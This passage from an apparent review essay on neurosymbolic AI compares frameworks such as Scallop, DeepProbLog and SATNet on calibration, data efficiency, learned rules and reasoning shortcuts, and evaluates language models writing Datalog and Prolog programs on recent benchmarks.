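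Richards and colleagues say the gaps are wide because Scallop's probabilities for the possible answers don't always add up to 1. Suppose the first image is equally likely to be a 3 or a 5, and the second a 4 or a 6. The exact probabilities are 0.25 for a sum of 7, 0.5 for 9 and 0.25 for 11. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only one of the two ways to get 9, so each sum receives 0.25, the total is 0.75, and 9 is no longer the most probable. Larger values of k reduce this problem, and exact inference removes it.

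A system's answers can be well calibrated even when its symbols are wrong. On Pathfinder, Scallop with k = 1 had an average gap of 0.026, smaller than the plain network's 0.036, although its dots and links were unrelated to the image. An operator could use those confidence scores to estimate how often the system was right, but not to detect that its explanations were meaningless.

### Learning from less data

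Richards and colleagues retrained the systems on small fractions of the data. Each cell gives the accuracy of the plain network first and that of Scallop second:

| Task | 5% of data | 10% of data | 25% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 17.8% / 91.7% | 27.9% / 94.5% | 93.1% / 96.4% |
| Counting 3s and 4s in three images | 93.0% / 95.0% | 96.0% / 96.8% | 97.8% / 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.1% / 30.1% | 50.1% / 41.5% | 58.8% / 51.6% |
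| Spoken words | 44.6% / 42.1% | 57.9% / 55.8% | 75.6% / 74.8% |

The gain is very large on sums but small on counting, because the plain network also learns to count quickly. On CIFAR-10, Scallop needs more data than the plain network. Richards and colleagues conclude that a program reduces the amount of training data needed mainly when the operation is known and some answers are rare in the training set.

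Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that Scallop's accuracy on handwritten formulas fell only from 97.85% to 92.95% when they used a quarter of the training data. They compared it with other neurosymbolic methods, the best of which did slightly better, falling from 98.5% to 93.3%. This shows that a general-purpose language can match a method designed for one task, but it doesn't show that the language needs less data than a plain network.

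The sixth claim therefore holds for tasks where a known rule replaces something the network would otherwise have to learn, such as adding, counting or planning a route. It doesn't hold for logic programs in general, because a program that only translates symbols into a class can make a system less accurate and easier to attack. Even the favorable robustness results on digits need to be confirmed with stronger attacks.

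### Comparisons between frameworks

There is much less evidence on which framework behaves best. *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) notes that the large variety of systems and benchmarks makes fair comparison difficult. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) implemented the same four tasks in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS, a Python framework that treats rules mostly as constraints on the network. They measured time and memory but not accuracy, robustness or calibration, and included no plain network.

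No framework was fastest to train on every task. On digit sums, DeepProbLog took 5.8 milliseconds per example and Scallop took 6.5. On a task with pictures of colored shapes, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds per example and Scallop took 13.

The question in the shapes task is whether there is a red shape above a blue circle. The Scallop rule that Sinha and colleagues print requires the red shape to be above the circle. The printed DeepProbLog rule leaves the relation as a variable, so read literally, it would also accept a red shape below the circle. The printed version may be an abbreviation of the code they ran. If it isn't, the two systems were solving different tasks, and a reader could learn this from the few lines of rules but not from measurements of time and memory.

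## Learned rules, pretrained networks and the need for gradients

In the systems described so far, a person writes the rules, and the network learns its symbols by being trained through those rules. A system can instead learn its rules from examples or get them from a language model, and it can take its symbols from a pretrained network.

### Learning rules by weighting candidates

For the family stories in the previous section, researchers wrote 92 rules by hand. Li and colleagues describe how Scallop can learn such rules instead. They all have the same form, so a single general rule covers them:

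```
kin(R3,A,C) :- kin(R1,A,B), kin(R2,B,C), compose(R1,R2,R3), A != C.
```

The fact compose(father, mother, grandmother) lets the program derive that C is A's grandmother if B is A's father and C is B's mother, so the system can learn rules by learning facts of this form. With 20 family relations, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 candidate facts. Each has a weight, which training raises if the candidate helps derive correct answers and lowers if it leads to wrong ones. Using all 8,000 at once would be slow, so training uses samples of 150, and the finished system keeps the 150 candidates with the highest weights.

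Inductive logic programming, an older field, searches for rules that derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Differentiable versions run weighted candidate rules together and use gradients to select among them. The candidates usually come from templates that fix the form of a rule. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* that designing these templates takes considerable expertise. A broad template also produces many candidates. Allowing a third relation in the condition would raise the number of candidates here from 8,000 to 160,000.

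In *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023), Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested this approach on the family stories. They set the initial weights by asking a language model to complete sentences such as "Mary's father's mother is her …". After training, 70 of the 92 highest-weighted rules matched the handwritten ones. The system answered 61.0% of questions correctly with the learned rules and 61.3% with the handwritten ones, so someone looking only at accuracy would hardly notice that the rules differed.

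Reading the rules is more informative. Three of the ten highest-weighted rules are that a daughter's aunt is a sister, that a son's uncle is a brother and that a daughter's uncle is a brother. Each is wrong when the aunt or uncle is the other parent's sibling, and therefore an in-law. A person can spot this mistake in a short list, but the full system keeps 150 rules, at least 58 of which are not on the handwritten list. Some weights also exceed 1, so a reader can't interpret them as probabilities.

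### Decoding a trained solver

SATNet, a differentiable solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible, learns rules without templates. Given the values of some true-or-false variables, such as the clues in a Sudoku, it fills in the rest. Its designers intended each row of its weight matrix to represent one condition, with entries of 1, −1 or 0, but the trained entries can be any numbers. When Li, Guo and colleagues rounded the trained entries for 4 × 4 Sudoku, the resulting rules solved none of the test puzzles.

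They found a better way to read the weights. For every pair of variables, the weights determine how many points the solver gives an assignment for making the two equal or different. These points can express any rule of propositional logic, sometimes with the help of extra variables. For example, "a or b" becomes one point if a is true, one point if b is true, and minus one point if a and b are equal. The three assignments that satisfy the rule each score 1, while making both variables false scores −1.

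Li, Guo and colleagues converted the learned preferences into a weighted logical formula and gave it to an exact solver. SATNet had solved 99.89% of the 4 × 4 test puzzles, and the decoded formula solved all of them. They then compared the formula with handwritten Sudoku rules on all 85,632 puzzles that have a unique solution and no unnecessary clues. The formula's best solution was always unique and correct. After adding the condition that a cell can't hold two digits, they proved that the formula never prefers an invalid board when a puzzle has several solutions.

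This is a much stronger check than test accuracy, but it requires the handwritten rules that learning was supposed to make unnecessary. For full-size 9 × 9 Sudoku, the decoded formula had hundreds of thousands of conditions, and after hours of computing the solvers had neither verified it nor found a counterexample. Even for 4 × 4 boards, the formula in the worked example has 2,977 conditions, compared with 320 in the handwritten version, so a person would struggle to read it even though a computer can check it.

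### When rules and symbols go wrong together

The Sudoku experiments gave SATNet the correct symbols. Learning is harder when a system has to discover both the symbols and the rules, because a mistake in one can hide a mistake in the other. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025).

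In their example, a system must decide whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum (1) or an even sum (0). The training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The network could learn to output only 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, while the rule layer learns to subtract the second symbol from the first:

| Digits | Symbols | Learned answer | Correct answer |
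|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

Bortolotti and colleagues don't count a change of names as a shortcut. If the network calls every 4 an "8" and the learned rule treats "8" as four, the system works and a person can rename the symbol. In the example, renaming doesn't help because the network has merged five digits into one symbol. For a small version of the task, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 joint shortcuts when the system also learns the rule.

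They compared DeepProbLog, which receives the rule, with a related system that also uses probabilistic logic but has to learn it. These are the F1 scores:

| Task | Rule | Answers | Digits | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum of two digits | Learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Odd or even sum | Given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Odd or even sum | Learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

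Learning the digit classifier and the rule together works reasonably well for sums, where a wrong classifier and a wrong rule cannot combine to give the right answers. When the task is to predict whether a sum is odd or even, nearly all the answers are right, but almost all the digits are wrong and the learned rule is no better than guessing. The outputs still obey the learned rule, but this means little if that rule is wrong.

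Symbol labels don't fully solve this problem. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues trained a learned-rule system without the even-odd pairs and then tested it on them. Its F1 score was 0.01 without digit labels and 0.40 with a label for every digit. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the rule layer directly on true digits and their answers. Reconstruction and entropy terms, two common remedies for shortcuts, improved neither the symbols nor the rules.

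Zhang and colleagues' system also learned symbols and rules together, with better results, but it had more help because the language model already associated words like "mother" with their meanings. The researchers also added constraints, such as the rule that if A is B's father, B must be A's son or daughter. Without the constraints, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 51.5%.

### Is training through the program necessary?

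The seventh claim is that the gains of these systems come from sending the error back through the rules. One way to test this is to train the same network on symbol labels instead, as Zhang and colleagues did for the part of their system that extracts family relations from text. The network identified 85.32% of relations correctly when trained on relation labels and 84.69% when trained through the program. Training through the program therefore produced slightly less accurate symbols, but needed no labels for them.

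A pretrained model may make both kinds of training unnecessary. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that developers should use foundation models, large models trained on broad data, as perception networks. In experiments, they gave such a model a few examples and prompted it for one symbol at a time, such as the digit in an image, then passed its replies to a handwritten program. The program still computes every answer, so the outputs are as valid as those from a network trained through it.

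They compared this arrangement with Scallop and with ISED, another method for training through a program. The table shows the best accuracy for each approach:

| Task | Trained through the program | Foundation model with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten formulas | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Family stories | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Questions about pictures of objects | 75.0% | 90.0% |
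| Leaf species | 82.3% | 50.9% |

Foundation models did better on two of the five tasks, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The large difference on family stories partly reflects a weak baseline, because Zhang and colleagues had reached 61% on the same benchmark with another Scallop-based system.

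Stein and colleagues also argue that networks trained through a program overfit to their datasets. When they added slight noise to the images of formulas, Scallop lost 21 points and the foundation model lost 6, which would still leave Scallop ahead by roughly 76% to 65%. On the sums, noise was enough to put the foundation model ahead.

Their most important evidence for checkability concerns Scallop's symbols on questions that Scallop answered correctly and the foundation model Gemini 2.0 Flash answered incorrectly. The symbols were right in none of these cases for the family stories, 14% for the pictures of objects and 16% for the leaves. Because these percentages cover only those questions, they don't measure how often Scallop's symbols are right overall. The leaf result is also uncertain because it depends on ten people's judgments of photographs, and they often disagreed, especially about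 texture.

One of the family stories shows how training can hide a fault in the rules. Gemini extracted the correct relations, but the program lacked the rules to derive an answer from them. Scallop got the right answer by producing the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Training through an incomplete program can thus teach a network to produce false facts that compensate for missing rules. With a fixed pretrained network, a missing rule causes a visible failure that a programmer can trace and repair.

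Stein and colleagues found that when Gemini answered alone, its accuracy on family stories fell as the chains of relations got longer, but when a program combined the relations, its accuracy stayed high. GPT-5.4, discussed in the previous section, benefited from rules in a similar way. Neither model learned through the rules. The robustness of digit sums likewise depends on exact addition, which would work just as well on the outputs of a digit network trained on labels.

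### What pretrained symbols can't provide

Training through a program is most justified when no existing model recognizes the task's symbols. Foundation models did poorly on leaf edges and textures, and a factory's private sensor readings may be even less familiar to them. Stein and colleagues recommend fine-tuning in such cases, which means training a foundation model further on a small amount of new data. But if the new data contain only final answers, the error still has to pass through the program, and shortcuts become possible again. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning brings back some of the risks.

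Pretrained symbols also contain ordinary mistakes. If errors are independent and always change the sum, an accuracy of 86% on sums of five digits corresponds to about 97% per digit, and Scallop's 97.5% corresponds to about 99.5%. Marconato and colleagues warn that foundation models can get even basic symbols wrong, so using them to label training data may add a lot of noise.

The system is also harder to check for two other reasons. Stein and colleagues prompt the model for a single reply, so the program receives each symbol as certain. Scallop's ways of combining probabilities all give the same result when the facts are certain, so the choice between them no longer matters, but the program can no longer report how doubtful an answer is. Foundation models are also far larger than the networks that researchers have certified as robust. A developer could use the large model's labels to train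 a small network, which existing verifiers might handle, but would then have to check how many of the large model's mistakes the small one had learned.

The seventh claim is therefore wrong about most of the gains in accuracy and robustness, which come from having the program, whether or not the network is trained through it. Training through the program reduces the need for symbol labels. This is valuable when final answers are plentiful, labels are expensive and no pretrained model can recognize the symbols. But the developer must then show that the answers determine the symbols, which is largely unnecessary when training on labels.

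### Programs written by language models

If a pretrained model supplies the symbols, writing the program may be the main remaining work. Language models can do much of this. In *DatalogBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 136 questions in plain English and had them write programs for Soufflé, a widely used Datalog engine. The best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote a correct program for 75.7% of them with one example and a single attempt. It reached 86.8% as a coding agent that could run its program and revise it up to three times.

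Running the programs removed nearly all the errors that a compiler can detect, such as undeclared relations. The remaining programs ran but computed the wrong thing, mostly in tasks with recursion. Suppose a model writes the recursive path rule from the first section with two variables swapped:

```
path(X,Y) :- path(X,Z), edge(Y,Z).
```

This compiles, and it gives the right answers if every road on the test map runs both ways. But on the original map, with one-way roads from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, it misses the path from 1 to 3 and reports a nonexistent one from 2 to 1.

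A single test can therefore give false confidence. Of the roughly 132 programs per run that Claude's agent got exactly right on the example it could see, 15 failed on other inputs. When Li, Jiang and colleagues altered correct programs by deleting rules or conditions or changing variables, tests on those other inputs detected 94.7% of the changes. Some of the undetected changes may have been harmless, but passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct.

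Mistakes can also enter when a model translates a legal text into rules. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Prolog programs from tax law, housing law, immigration decisions and airline baggage policies. The program applied the wrong legal rule in more than 90% of the hard housing cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong in every attempt. A logic engine runs such a program as written, so it produces a valid proof of a wrong answer.

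Whether writing a program helped also depended on the task. On hard baggage cases, o3 scored 90.8% when it saw worked examples and wrote a program, but 37.8% when it answered directly. On hard yes-or-no questions about tax law, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 70 when it answered directly and at most 44 when it wrote a program.

Dou and colleagues also used language models to write the benchmark's reference programs. They accepted a program if it ran and gave the known answer, and people checked a sample. On a yes-or-no question, a program with the wrong rules has a good chance of passing this test, and label supervision has the same weakness.

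Automatic checks can at least reject some faulty programs before they run. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Datalog queries to find relevant parts of a codebase. A parser first rejects malformed queries and returns its error messages to the model. Further checks look for misunderstandings of Datalog that are common among language models. Soufflé runs the query only after these checks.

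*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses Datalog to check a language model's reasoning about code. It represents the model's claims about the code as Datalog facts and its inferences as rules. The Datalog engine Soufflé can then test whether a conclusion follows from the claims, but checking that the claims are true of the code requires a separate method.

None of these tools can determine whether the rules express what the user wanted. If a trusted program exists, comparing the rules with it on many inputs will find some differences, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of recursive Datalog programs whether they always agree. Somebody who understands the task therefore has to read the rules. This is often manageable, since the reference programs in *DatalogBench* average about five rules, though the longest has 57. That person should pay most attention to recursion, where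 the agents made most of their remaining mistakes, and test the recursive rules on cases that the model didn't see.
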